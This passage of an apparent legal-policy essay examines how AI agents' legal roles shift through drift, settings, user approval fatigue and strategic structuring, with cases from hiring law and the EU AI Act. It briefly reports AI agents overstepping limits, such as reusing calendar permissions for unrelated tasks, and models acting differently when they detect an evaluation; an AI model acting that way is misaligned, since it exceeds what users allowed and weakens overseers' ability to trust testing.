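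Mukherjee and Chang would stop trying to determine who controlled what. They call the behaviour of modern agents "fluid" because it is partly random, changes with the user's reactions and adapts to new settings, and they argue that this prevents anyone from reliably separating the human's contribution from the machine's. In high-impact or safety-critical fields, they suggest strict liability for developers and wider liability for organisations that deploy AI. An organisation that could show good testing, monitoring and oversight would pay less. For common, less serious harms, they propose compensation without proof of fault, modelled on the American fund for vaccine injuries.

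This removes the premise that caused the trouble, since a deployer would be liable however little it supervised. It would still be uncertain whether arranging business travel counts as a high-impact field, which seems unlikely, and whether the firm's testing was good enough for the reduction. The second question could easily turn into another list of factors.

*Operational Agency* is more conservative. It keeps liability based on human fault and uses three features of the system as evidence of that fault: its goal-directedness for intent, its capacity to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. A graph then connects these features to the choices of developers, deployers and users. In the hotel's case, a court might ask whether the agent pursued refunds without regard to accuracy, whether it could predict that a fraud report would freeze the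 account, and who decided that no check was necessary before it accused anyone. The last question is a good one, but an ordinary negligence claim would also raise it. Inferring a person's foresight from the system's is less reliable, because the software may predict a consequence that nobody at the firm or the vendor had thought of.

The proposals also disagree about evidence. Yao relies on a complete, timestamped log, while Mukherjee and Chang think that logs record inputs and outputs but cannot trace how an idea originated when a person and a system keep adapting to each other. Yao's approach works better for the fraud report, because the log would show a single message, when it was sent and the steps before it. Mukherjee and Chang's doubt is more serious for a hiring agent whose ratings shift gradually over thousands of applicants. The company with the most to lose usually holds the log.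 Yao would let a court draw conclusions against a company that kept a poor one, though he concedes that nobody has yet tested his scheme against actual court decisions. He also warns that users may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without thinking.

Soder and colleagues acknowledge that measuring an agent's autonomy is an open research problem. It is difficult partly because autonomy depends on tools, permissions and how people work with the system, as well as on the model. The engineering firm's agent might drop from level 5 to level 4 overnight because somebody switched on approval for payments.

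## Why an AI system's classification does not stay fixed

Switching on payment approval is one of many changes that can undo a classification. Customers put the same model to different uses, vendors alter default settings and replace models, agents bring in outside services, and users gradually stop checking. None of this requires a new contract, so the parties may not notice that the facts behind their roles have changed.

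### One model in many roles

A vendor sells the same model to thousands of customers, so a finding about its role for one customer may not apply to the others. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists agents running on the company's Claude models that retrieve patients' medical records, trade cryptocurrency and sort customer-service requests, though some may have been working in simulations.

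An AI system's role can be unclear even inside one company. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, describes a hypothetical employer that gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. The personnel department still ranks job candidates by hand, but some of its staff use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates systematically. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. A low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers.

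Customers also differ in how much work they hand over. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared use of OpenAI's agent Codex with use of its chatbot, ChatGPT. In June 2026 Codex produced 99.8% of the two products' combined output for OpenAI's own staff, 63.3% for other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. The paper attributes such gaps partly to access to files, management's expectations and the availability of people to review the work.

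An agent that is reliable in one setting may not be reliable in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic let an AI agent run a vending machine in its offices, where an improved version did much better than the first. But at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

### Settings, updates and memory

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve each action unless they chose otherwise. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most individual and team plans since 14 August 2026 have started in a mode where an automated check reviews actions and blocks risky ones. Enterprise customers at first had to opt in, so two companies on different plans could use the same model on the same day with different amounts of human involvement. Human involvement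 can also change within a session, since Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in total.

A coding agent rarely makes decisions about people, so this change probably altered few legal roles. A similar default in a recruitment agent would matter a great deal, because an employer that stopped reviewing the agent's output would be making automated decisions under California's privacy rules. Firms can choose settings for their legal effect, but in the recruitment case the vendor would have changed the customer's legal position.

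Customers can also change what a system does without editing its code. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer uses the vendor's interface to adjust the weights in a hiring tool and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, so the tool recommends different people.

Updating one AI system can affect others that use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. The first system's vendor retrains it to be more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system then receives estimates unlike those its vendor tested it on, and may perform worse even though nobody has altered it.

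Memory can change an agent even without an update. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes agents that drift from their intended role as they act on what they have accumulated over many exchanges. It also describes agents that take permissions users granted for one purpose and use them in other activities. An agent given calendar access only for booking trips might later use it to rearrange meetings, which its credentials would still allow.

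### Parties that join during a task

An agent can also add to the list of parties while it works. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an agent that delegates to three others, which retrieve documents, write code and draft emails. Under the EU AI Act, this could be one system or four, depending on whether anyone markets the sub-agents separately. They add that the draft European standards do not cover agents that delegate to other agents or connect to tools outside their original catalogue.

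Contractors also bring in subcontractors, but they normally leave a contract or an invoice that a court can read. When an AI agent brings in a sub-agent, the only record may be a line in a log, and the user may know nothing about it. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) could not really perceive what the sub-agents were doing.

The volume of agents' work makes it harder to follow. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. *How agents are transforming work* reports that the heaviest users among OpenAI's staff regularly generate over 60 hours of agent work a day each, the equivalent of more than two and a half agents running around the clock.

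### Users approve more as they gain experience

Anthropic's February 2026 study measured in detail how supervision changes, using two sources. In Claude Code, the company could follow whole sessions. For agents that customers had built on its models, it could see only single actions, and it had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 of them. In the study, a "turn" runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

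| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier, or less experienced users | Later, or more experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Length of the longest turns (99.9th percentile) | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
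| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Long unattended runs were still rare. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. For customer-built agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

Growing trust may not explain all of the rise in automatic approval. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users, and they may have been more permissive from the start. Some new users may not have found the setting yet. The Claude Code figures mostly concern software, which people can test more easily than legal or medical advice.

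Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. It concedes that harder tasks may also explain why these users interrupt more often. If Anthropic is right, the legal effect of this shift depends on the test. A user who approves everything but can stop the agent keeps the right to control it, which is what matters under the common law of agency. But under California's rules, occasionally interrupting the agent does not replace reviewing its output.

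Anthropic's August figures give less reason to think that users pay attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks bypassed. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one routine request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these numbers to justify its new default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with more at stake may do better. The decline is still a problem for any test that depends on human review, because the same reviewer could satisfy the test early in a session and fail it later.

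In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of the 107 software practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they had become less careful over time. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so a court should hesitate to infer from it what a firm wanted its agent to do.

Supervision can also tighten again after it has slackened. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, participants sometimes checked less on purpose because little was at stake, and sometimes without noticing it. One participant became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. A system's decisional weight can therefore rise and fall within the same office as people check its output less or more closely.

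### Duties that come before the facts

A totality test is based on what happened, but many of the duties that depend on its result must be met beforehand, such as California's notice about automated decisions and the AI Act's conformity assessment.

Suppose the recruiter in Hamburg reads every application in January and disagrees with the agent's rating in 300 of 1,000 cases. The company reasonably treats the agent as an aid. By September she only skims the applications and disagrees with the rating in 5 of 1,000 cases, and a court might well find that the agent made those decisions. If the company needed the applicants' explicit consent under Article 22 of the GDPR, it is now too late to get it. To comply, the company would have had to predict in January how carefully the recruiter would read in September.

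Employers have a mild form of this problem with human workers, since they must decide on payday whether to withhold tax. But by then they know who set the hours and who supplied the tools. For a product that only ranks CVs, the AI Act avoids much of the difficulty because the provider knows its own stated purpose in advance. But a general-purpose agent might start comparing job candidates as part of some wider task, although nobody deployed it for that. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases, because it depends on identifying a party that changed the system's purpose.

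Testing before deployment cannot fully settle an AI system's classification. Anthropic concludes that an agent's autonomy in practice depends on the model, the user and the product. Models may also act differently when they detect an evaluation, which makes good behaviour in a test less reliable evidence of how they will behave once deployed.

### Drift as a "substantial modification"

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, so it matters whether gradual drift counts as an unplanned change of that kind. Nannini and colleagues apply the AI Act's definition to three kinds of change. An agent that picks tools from a documented list, or uses information from the current session, has not been substantially modified if the provider foresaw and tested that behaviour. An agent whose model keeps learning from users' data may have been, but Article 43(4)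 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented. The hardest case is an agent that finds new uses for its tools or accumulates memory that gradually changes its behaviour.

They see a deeper mismatch with the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, from which the idea of substantial modification partly comes. Under the Blue Guide, a software change creates a new product only if somebody makes the modified version available or puts it into service, and drift involves no such event. The Act's own definition omits this condition, so it fits drift better, but a provider could still argue that a growing memory is the system working as designed and not a change to it.

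Small updates can also add up to a large change. Suppose a vendor retrains a hiring tool every month, and each time its accuracy for older applicants falls by half a percentage point. No single update looks substantial, but after a year the loss is six points. Schnurr would generally exempt routine updates from the rule, but suggests checking periodically whether together they amount to a substantial modification. The series that published his paper had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from the exemption but have to pay for the checks.

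Such a check needs a baseline, and general-purpose systems usually have none, because nobody has assessed them for a particular purpose. The Act may also not apply to an older agent that drifts without any redesign. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly, with an exception for those intended for public authorities.

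It may also be impossible to prove that drift happened. Suppose an agent rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants in March and 65 of 1,000 in June. Even if the agent and the mix of applicants stayed the same, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. To find out whether the agent had changed, an expert would have to run both versions on the same applications many times, which requires a copy of the agent's tools, memory and rules as they stood in March. Without that copy, as Nannini and colleagues put it, drift and ordinary variation "become indistinguishable".

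An April 2026 paper, written before the EU postponed the relevant duties, concludes that providers cannot lawfully market high-risk agents whose drift they cannot trace. This conclusion rests on the provider's duty to show that its system complies, so it would hold even if drift never counted as a substantial modification.

### Classifying periods and single operations

Human working relationships also change over time. An employer may stop checking a trusted assistant's work, or a freelancer with many clients may end up with one. Courts can deal with this by classifying the relationship over a shorter period. US federal wage law calculates overtime week by week. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld a ruling that Uber's London drivers were working whenever they had the app switched on, were in their licensed area and were ready to accept trips. The GDPR goes further and assigns roles for each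 processing operation.

Dividing time into periods works better for software settings than for the supervision of people, because a log can show when somebody turned off payment approval, whereas few employers could say when they stopped checking a human assistant's work. It works less well for attention, because there may be no particular day on which the Hamburg recruiter stopped reading properly. It also helps more with money than with advance duties, since a company can pay overtime for a past week but cannot give notice of a decision it has already made.

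To classify an agent by period or by operation, a court would need a record of:

- the model version, settings and permissions in force at each moment
- the tools the agent could reach and the contents of its memory
- every action, sub-agent and outside service, with the time
- who approved what, which files they had opened and for how long

Nannini and colleagues recommend saving the agent's state at set intervals and raising an automatic alert when its behaviour moves too far from the assessed baseline. The vendor often cannot assemble the whole record. Anthropic, for example, says it cannot reliably link separate requests from its customers' agents into sessions or see whether a person reviews the results later. A complete record would require combining the vendor's logs with those of the deployer and any other company whose sub-agents took part.

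If the engineering firm's agent takes 400 steps for each trip and books 50 trips a week, it produces just over a million steps a year. Storing them is probably cheap. Replaying them is harder, because it requires old versions of the model that the vendor may have retired. The records also contain personal data. The Spanish data protection authority wants strict limits on how long agents keep data in memory and a way to erase it, so a firm may have to delete records that a court later needs. Recording how long a recruiter looks at each file is also workplace surveillance. These problems are modest for an agent with one task, a fixed list of tools and no memory between sessions, but much greater for a general-purpose agent that keeps information about its users and calls on other companies' agents.

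## Structuring to avoid a role

An AI system's legal position can change unintentionally, as when a recruiter gradually stops reading applications. Companies can also change it deliberately through strategic structuring, which is usually lawful. Whether this does harm depends on whether the change also affects the people the duties protect.

### The cheapest fact to change

Suppose a court uses five factors to decide whether the vendor of a hiring tool is the employer's legal agent, and the vendor is an agent if the score reaches 0.5. The numbers are illustrative, and no court assigns weights like these. The costs are what the vendor and the employer would together pay each year to remove a factor, in arbitrary units.

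| Factor | Weight | Present in this tool? | Cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects applicants without review | 0.25 | Yes | 1 |
| Ranks applicants | 0.30 | Yes | 10 |
| Vendor sets the criteria | 0.20 | No | None |
| Recruiters rarely override it | 0.15 | Yes | 5 |
| Sold as replacing recruiters | 0.10 | No | None |

The tool scores 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.70, so the vendor is an agent. The employer then pays a reviewer to approve each batch of rejections before the software sends them, and she approves every batch unread. Adding the reviewer costs 1 and removes the first factor, which lowers the score to 0.45. The vendor is no longer an agent, although the tool still rejects the same applicants. A court that measured decisional weight, as Chang proposes, would ignore the reviewer, because the software's output still decides every case.

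No other single change works as cheaply. Getting recruiters to override the tool more often would cost 5 and leave the score at 0.55. Removing the ranking would lower the score to 0.40 but cost 10, because the ranking is most of what the employer is paying for.

If any one factor were enough to make the vendor an agent, the companies would have to remove all three, at a cost of 1 + 10 + 5 = 16. If escaping the role saved them 8 a year in compliance work and legal claims, they would restructure under the weighted test but accept the role under this stricter one. California's ABC test is strict in this way. A test that finds a role only when every factor is present has the opposite effect, because the companies can escape the role by removing any one factor.

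### Strategic classification

Computer scientists study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with the finding that students do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school selected students by the number of books their parents own, parents could buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Their model is a game with two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features. Contestant sees the rule and may change its features before Jury applies it, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants to classify Contestant correctly by its original features. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, and Contestant changes its features only if a change that gets it accepted costs less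 than 2. In the hiring example, the court is Jury, the two companies are Contestant, and the gain is 8.

If the costs have a simple structure, like the price of extra books, Jury can allow for the changes in advance and get arbitrarily close to the best possible result. A school that wants children from homes with 100 books, and knows families will buy up to 50 more, can require 150. Families who already own 100 must then buy 50 more, so honest applicants bear part of the cost.

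Moving the threshold works less well for the hiring tool. A threshold of 0.45 would catch the employer with the nominal reviewer, but also an employer whose reviewer reads every application and seldom disagrees with a good ranking. Both arrangements score 0.45, so no threshold can separate them, and the court has to find out whether the reviewer reads the files.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of the revenue a spammer would lose by changing a message. Their method classified the reviews better than a standard one, even with little gaming and significant errors in the estimate. This is mildly encouraging for courts, which can only guess what a change costs a company.

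For less orderly costs, they prove that finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves, under a similar assumption, that no efficient method can find even a locally optimal rule, one that small changes would not improve. These results matter for software that classifies people by thousands of features, but hardly for a role test with five yes-or-no factors, which have only 32 combinations.

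A more relevant limitation is that the model counts every change as gaming, because Jury's goal is to classify people by their original features. A family that buys 50 books and reads them to its children has arguably earned the place. An employer that hires a reviewer who really reads the files has given applicants something the law was meant to secure.

### Contracts, companies and labels

Deliveroo, the food delivery company, changed its riders' contracts in a way that took little effort but was not a sham. In November 2016, a union asked Deliveroo to recognise it for collective bargaining on behalf of riders in Camden and Kentish Town, in London, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary* (2023). The Central Arbitration Committee, which decides such disputes, heard the case in May 2017. By then, the riders' contracts contained a very broad and "recently introduced" clause that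 let them send a substitute, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Not Delivering*. The clause mattered because an employee normally has to do the work personally.

The union lost, and the Supreme Court dismissed its appeal in November 2023. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *No collective bargaining rights for Deliveroo drivers* (2023) reports that riders had a virtually unfettered right to appoint a substitute, that Deliveroo did not police its use, and that the Court thought the right totally inconsistent with an employment relationship. New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2023) notes that the Committee had also examined how the clause worked in practice, so the right did not exist only on paper. But Deliveroo did not dismiss riders for declining too many orders, so a rider who didn't want a job could usually leave it for somebody else, and most riders would have had little need for a substitute. The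 clause probably affected their legal position far more than it affected how they worked.

While courts were still disagreeing about whether its drivers were employees, FedEx stopped signing contracts with individuals. The company says that since 2011 it has contracted only with incorporated businesses that treat their drivers as employees. It later expanded a model in which an "independent service provider" runs several routes and hires the drivers. FedEx still agreed in 2015 to pay $228 million to settle with California drivers who had worked under the old arrangement.

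The new model gives drivers an employer that owes them overtime and pays payroll taxes, which is much of what the plaintiffs had wanted. But that employer is smaller than FedEx and has less money. A driver who wants to hold FedEx liable as well has to show that the two companies employ her jointly, which courts decide with another multi-factor test.

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that passes payment messages between banks, relied on its description of itself. It handled 2.5 billion messages in 2005. It kept copies for 124 days in two centres, one in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury demanded access to the American copies, and SWIFT complied with 64 subpoenas. The press revealed this in June 2006.

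SWIFT maintained that it was only an intermediary acting for the banks. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), from the EU regulators' group that preceded the European Data Protection Board, rejected this. SWIFT's management set the standards for payment orders, chose the locations of its operating centres, and could change its services without the banks' consent. Management had also negotiated terms with the Treasury and deliberately kept this from the banks. The Working Party concluded that SWIFT was a controller, regardless of its label in the contracts, and that the banks shared responsibility to a lesser degree. SWIFT responded with a rebuttal of more than 60 pages, according to Mondaq's *EU regulators fast to condemn SWIFT*.

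The functional test gave a clear answer only after the leak. Until then, some national authorities had relied on SWIFT's description of itself when they authorised banks to process data. A test based on what a company actually does therefore depends on the regulator having accurate information about the company.

Tesla has classified its driving software at a level that requires a human supervisor. The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the software steers and brakes while the driver watches the road, and from Level 3 upwards the software does the driving while it is switched on. California requires companies that test Level 3 or above on public roads to hold a permit and report how often a human had to take over. In 2020, Tesla's lawyers told the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving"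 package was Level 2 and would remain so on general release. Tesla could therefore give customers the feature without a testing permit or those reports.

The driver is in the same position as the reviewer in the hiring example, but has a much stronger reason to pay attention. Tesla's marketing suggested a larger role for the system, and in 2022 the same department accused the company of misleading buyers with names such as "Autopilot". Level 2 status also does not protect Tesla from product defect claims. In August 2025 a Miami jury assigned it a third of the fault for a fatal 2019 crash involving a driver who had been using Autopilot, and awarded about $243 million against it.

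### New York City's law on hiring tools

The best evidence on structuring by users of AI comes from a law that lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to an "automated employment decision tool". This is a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that issues a simplified output such as a score or recommendation. Employers must also use it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool to screen people only if:

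- an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year
- the employer has published a summary of the results on its website
- the employer has told candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. In the city's example, it selects 48% of the men and 47% of the women, so the "impact ratio" for women is 0.979. The law sets no minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice may be discriminatory. A published audit could therefore help someone sue the employer.

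The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed "substantially assist or replace" to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, weights it more than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. The law applies to an employer that gives the software's score 34% of the weight and experience and education 33% each, but it no longer applies if the employer moves one percentage point from the score to experience.

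A criterion's weight also differs from its influence. If all the shortlisted applicants have the same degree and the same years of experience, the software's score alone determines their order, even if it has the lowest weight of the three criteria. An employer could therefore stay outside the second situation even though the software's score determined who got an interview.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports what employers did in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a job seeker might. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Eleven employers had published both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

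These figures do not show how often employers broke the law, because an employer without an audit might use no such tool, might not know about the law, or might have decided that its tool is outside the definition. The paper's term for this uncertainty is "null compliance". As with Chang's test, two employers that use identical software can get different legal results. Of the 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another employer had published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was outside the law.

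The published results were also suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that benchmark. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. The researchers suggest that lawyers may see breaking the city's law as less risky than giving evidence to a plaintiff. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. Each day of use is a separate violation, so a year of use could cost about $547,500, but a discrimination case can cost much more.

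The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. Compliance may therefore have been somewhat better than the search suggests. But when the researchers contacted employers to check for anything they had missed, they found only two more audit reports.

New York City's enforcement gave employers little reason to worry. The state comptroller examined it from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same group. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local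 Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes one case in which the hotline told the caller to complain to the employer.

All 32 companies had published audits, so they had in effect accepted that the law might cover them. The 17 problems the comptroller found concern the quality of those audits, the auditors' independence and how the companies published the results. They don't show how many other employers wrongly decided they were exempt, which matters most for structuring.

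The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Those measures are the most likely to uncover employers that have classified themselves as outside the law.

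Enforcement may now become tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes an agency with more money, more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

### When courts look past the paper

Courts can disregard structuring that exists only in a contract. In *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011), twenty men who cleaned cars for a company had signed contracts that described them as self-employed. The terms let them send substitutes and obliged neither side to offer or accept work. In practice, the company expected the men to turn up and do the work themselves. The UK Supreme Court held that they were employees because the written terms did not reflect the real agreement. It also held that courts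 should consider the parties' relative bargaining power when deciding what they really agreed.

*Uber v Aslam* (2021) went further. Uber's terms presented it as a booking agent for drivers who contracted directly with passengers. Lord Leggatt, writing for the Court, refused to start from those terms, because Parliament had passed the statute to protect people who cannot negotiate their contracts. He looked at how Uber ran the service. Uber set the fares, penalised drivers who declined too many trips, used passengers' ratings to manage drivers and restricted their contact with passengers.

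Deliveroo won two years later in the same court, even though the Committee had also examined how its contract worked in practice. Such an examination exposes a term that nobody follows, like the car cleaners' substitution clause, but helps little against a term that people do follow but that makes little difference to them.

In February 2022, Australia's High Court held in *Personnel Contracting* and *Jamsek* that if the parties have put their whole agreement in writing, their status depends on the rights and duties in the contract, not on how they behaved afterwards, unless the contract is a sham or is later varied. The contract's label for the relationship is still not decisive. In *Personnel Contracting*, a labourer was an employee even though his contract called him a self-employed contractor, because it gave the labour-hire company the right to direct his work.

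Under this approach, the High Court held in *Jamsek* that two truck drivers were contractors. They had been employees until the mid-1980s, when their company told them that it could not guarantee their jobs unless they bought their trucks and became contractors. They formed partnerships with their wives and drove for the same business for about thirty more years.

Parliament reversed this approach in the main federal employment statute, the Fair Work Act. Since August 2024, the Act has required courts to determine the "real substance, practical reality and true nature" of the relationship, and to consider how the parties carry out the contract. Contractors who earn above a set income can opt out. The amendment does not cover tax or compulsory pension contributions, so a company may still benefit from careful drafting in those areas.

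For an AI system, it could matter a great deal whether a court looks at the contract or at practice. A vendor's terms might require the employer to review every recommendation. A court that looked only at the contract would then treat the software as an aid, while one that looked at practice would need evidence about what the recruiters did.

### Whether AI makes avoidance cheaper

FedEx had to replace its contracts with thousands of drivers, who knew how closely it had controlled them and could testify about it. A software vendor, by contrast, can change a default setting for all its customers in one update. Rejected applicants see only the rejection, so they are poor witnesses to how the employer uses the tool. If customers configure everything, as Workday argues its customers do, a vendor may already offer the settings that a favourable classification requires.

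AI could also help a company find the cheapest change that avoids a role. A lawyer can compare the 32 combinations of five yes-or-no factors by hand, but twenty on/off settings produce more than a million combinations, which a program could check against a model of how courts decide. Such models exist for worker classification, including Blue J's. A company could enter its own facts and change them one at a time until the predicted role changed. Nobody seems to have shown that companies do this to escape roles, and predictions for AI vendors would rest on very few decided cases.

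Legislators could use the same method first. *Shelter Check* (2022), by Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, proposes that governments use AI to find tax avoidance strategies in the law and close the gaps before taxpayers exploit them. For role tests, an agency could check a draft definition against a large set of invented arrangements. New York might then have noticed that moving one percentage point takes an employer outside its rule.

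A simpler use may be more likely. Language models can write a plausible, individual reason for each of 1,000 rejections, which a reviewer could sign without opening a file. That would make it harder to tell a nominal reviewer from a real one on paper, so courts would depend even more on records of how long the reviewer spent on each file.

### Vague standards and sharp rules

Tax lawyers have argued for decades about whether vague standards or precise rules better prevent avoidance. David Weisbach defended standards in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). In most areas of law, a rule that gives the wrong answer in a rare case does little damage, because the case stays rare. In tax, advisers notice the mistake and people rearrange their affairs to exploit it, so the rare case becomes common. Legislators add an exception, advisers find a gap in it, and the rules become more complicated than a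 broad standard would have been.

Role tests become less reliable when companies can write contracts to satisfy their factors. A right to send a substitute was a sensible sign of independence for a tradesman who might send his assistant. It became less informative once companies could write it into standard contracts for couriers.

Vagueness is hard to preserve, however. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) models people who don't know which of several rules a decision-maker will apply, and lets the decision-maker choose how many candidate rules to reveal. Courts have less freedom because they publish reasons, and each judgment narrows the range of possible rules. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about secret rules, which outsiders can often work out from the results.

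The hiring example also shows that vagueness may discourage real changes rather than nominal ones. Suppose the employer could hire a reviewer who reads the files and overrules the tool when it is wrong. This costs 1 + 5 = 6 and lowers the score to 0.30. If the companies know that a court will disregard a nominal reviewer, they gain 8 − 6 = 2 by paying for a real one. If there is a 50% chance that the court will accept a nominal reviewer, they gain 4 − 1 = 3 on average by hiring her, so they choose her instead.

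The problem gets worse if the standard is so vague that even real review might not meet it. With a 70% chance of success, real review has an expected value of 5.6 and costs 6, so the companies would not pay for it. Uncertainty therefore deters expensive changes more than cheap ones, and the cheap ones are more likely to be cosmetic.

A penalty for failed avoidance makes real review the better choice again if the companies lose more than 2 whenever a court rejects their nominal reviewer, provided they can be sure that a court will accept real review. This supports combining a penalty with a standard that is vague about artificial arrangements but clear about what a company can safely do.

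New York's experience doesn't clearly support either side of the debate. The statute began with a vague phrase, "substantially assist", and the city replaced it with a definition whose boundary is easy to find. But employers could also have interpreted the vague phrase in their own favour, with little risk because there was so little enforcement.

Some of the changes that sharp rules encourage are what legislators want, as when FedEx's drivers gained an employer. This is harder to say of the company that stopped using hiring tools for New York jobs. It obeyed the law, which restricts only the use of unaudited tools. But its applicants got neither a tested tool nor any information about bias among the people who now screen them, because the law does not require audits of human recruiters.

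## Alternatives to weighing all the factors

Legislators who distrust totality tests have tried several alternatives. Some laws keep the factors but change who has to prove them. Others shorten the list, add a category between the existing ones, or set a numeric threshold. A few attach the duty to an act, so nobody has to decide the role first. Most of these approaches have been used for human workers, which gives some idea of how they would work for AI.

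### Presumptions the company must rebut

The European Union's *Platform Work Directive* (Directive 2024/2831) covers companies such as Uber and Glovo that organise paid work through an app and manage it with automated systems. Under Article 5, a court that finds facts indicating "direction and control" must presume that the worker is an employee, unless the platform proves otherwise under national law. The presumption does not apply to tax, criminal or social security proceedings unless a member state extends it, so a courier who is treated as an employee in a wage claim could be taxed as a contractor.

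Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), a Hungarian report on an EUobserver survey. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. The main Czech provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark.

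The European Commission can take states that miss a directive's deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a directive on whistleblowers. But a directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a courier in Berlin cannot yet use the presumption against a platform. *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that unions also fear some governments will weaken existing labour laws.

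The presumption is weaker than the versions the EU's institutions took into their negotiations. Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive* compares them. The Commission's version applied if two of five criteria were met, and the Council's if three of seven were. The Parliament's version presumed that every platform worker was an employee, with no criteria. The final text leaves each state to write its own presumption.

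The article's main objection is that a worker must show direction and control before the presumption applies, and in many cases that evidence would have won the case without any presumption. A presumption normally helps somebody who cannot prove one fact by letting her prove an easier one.

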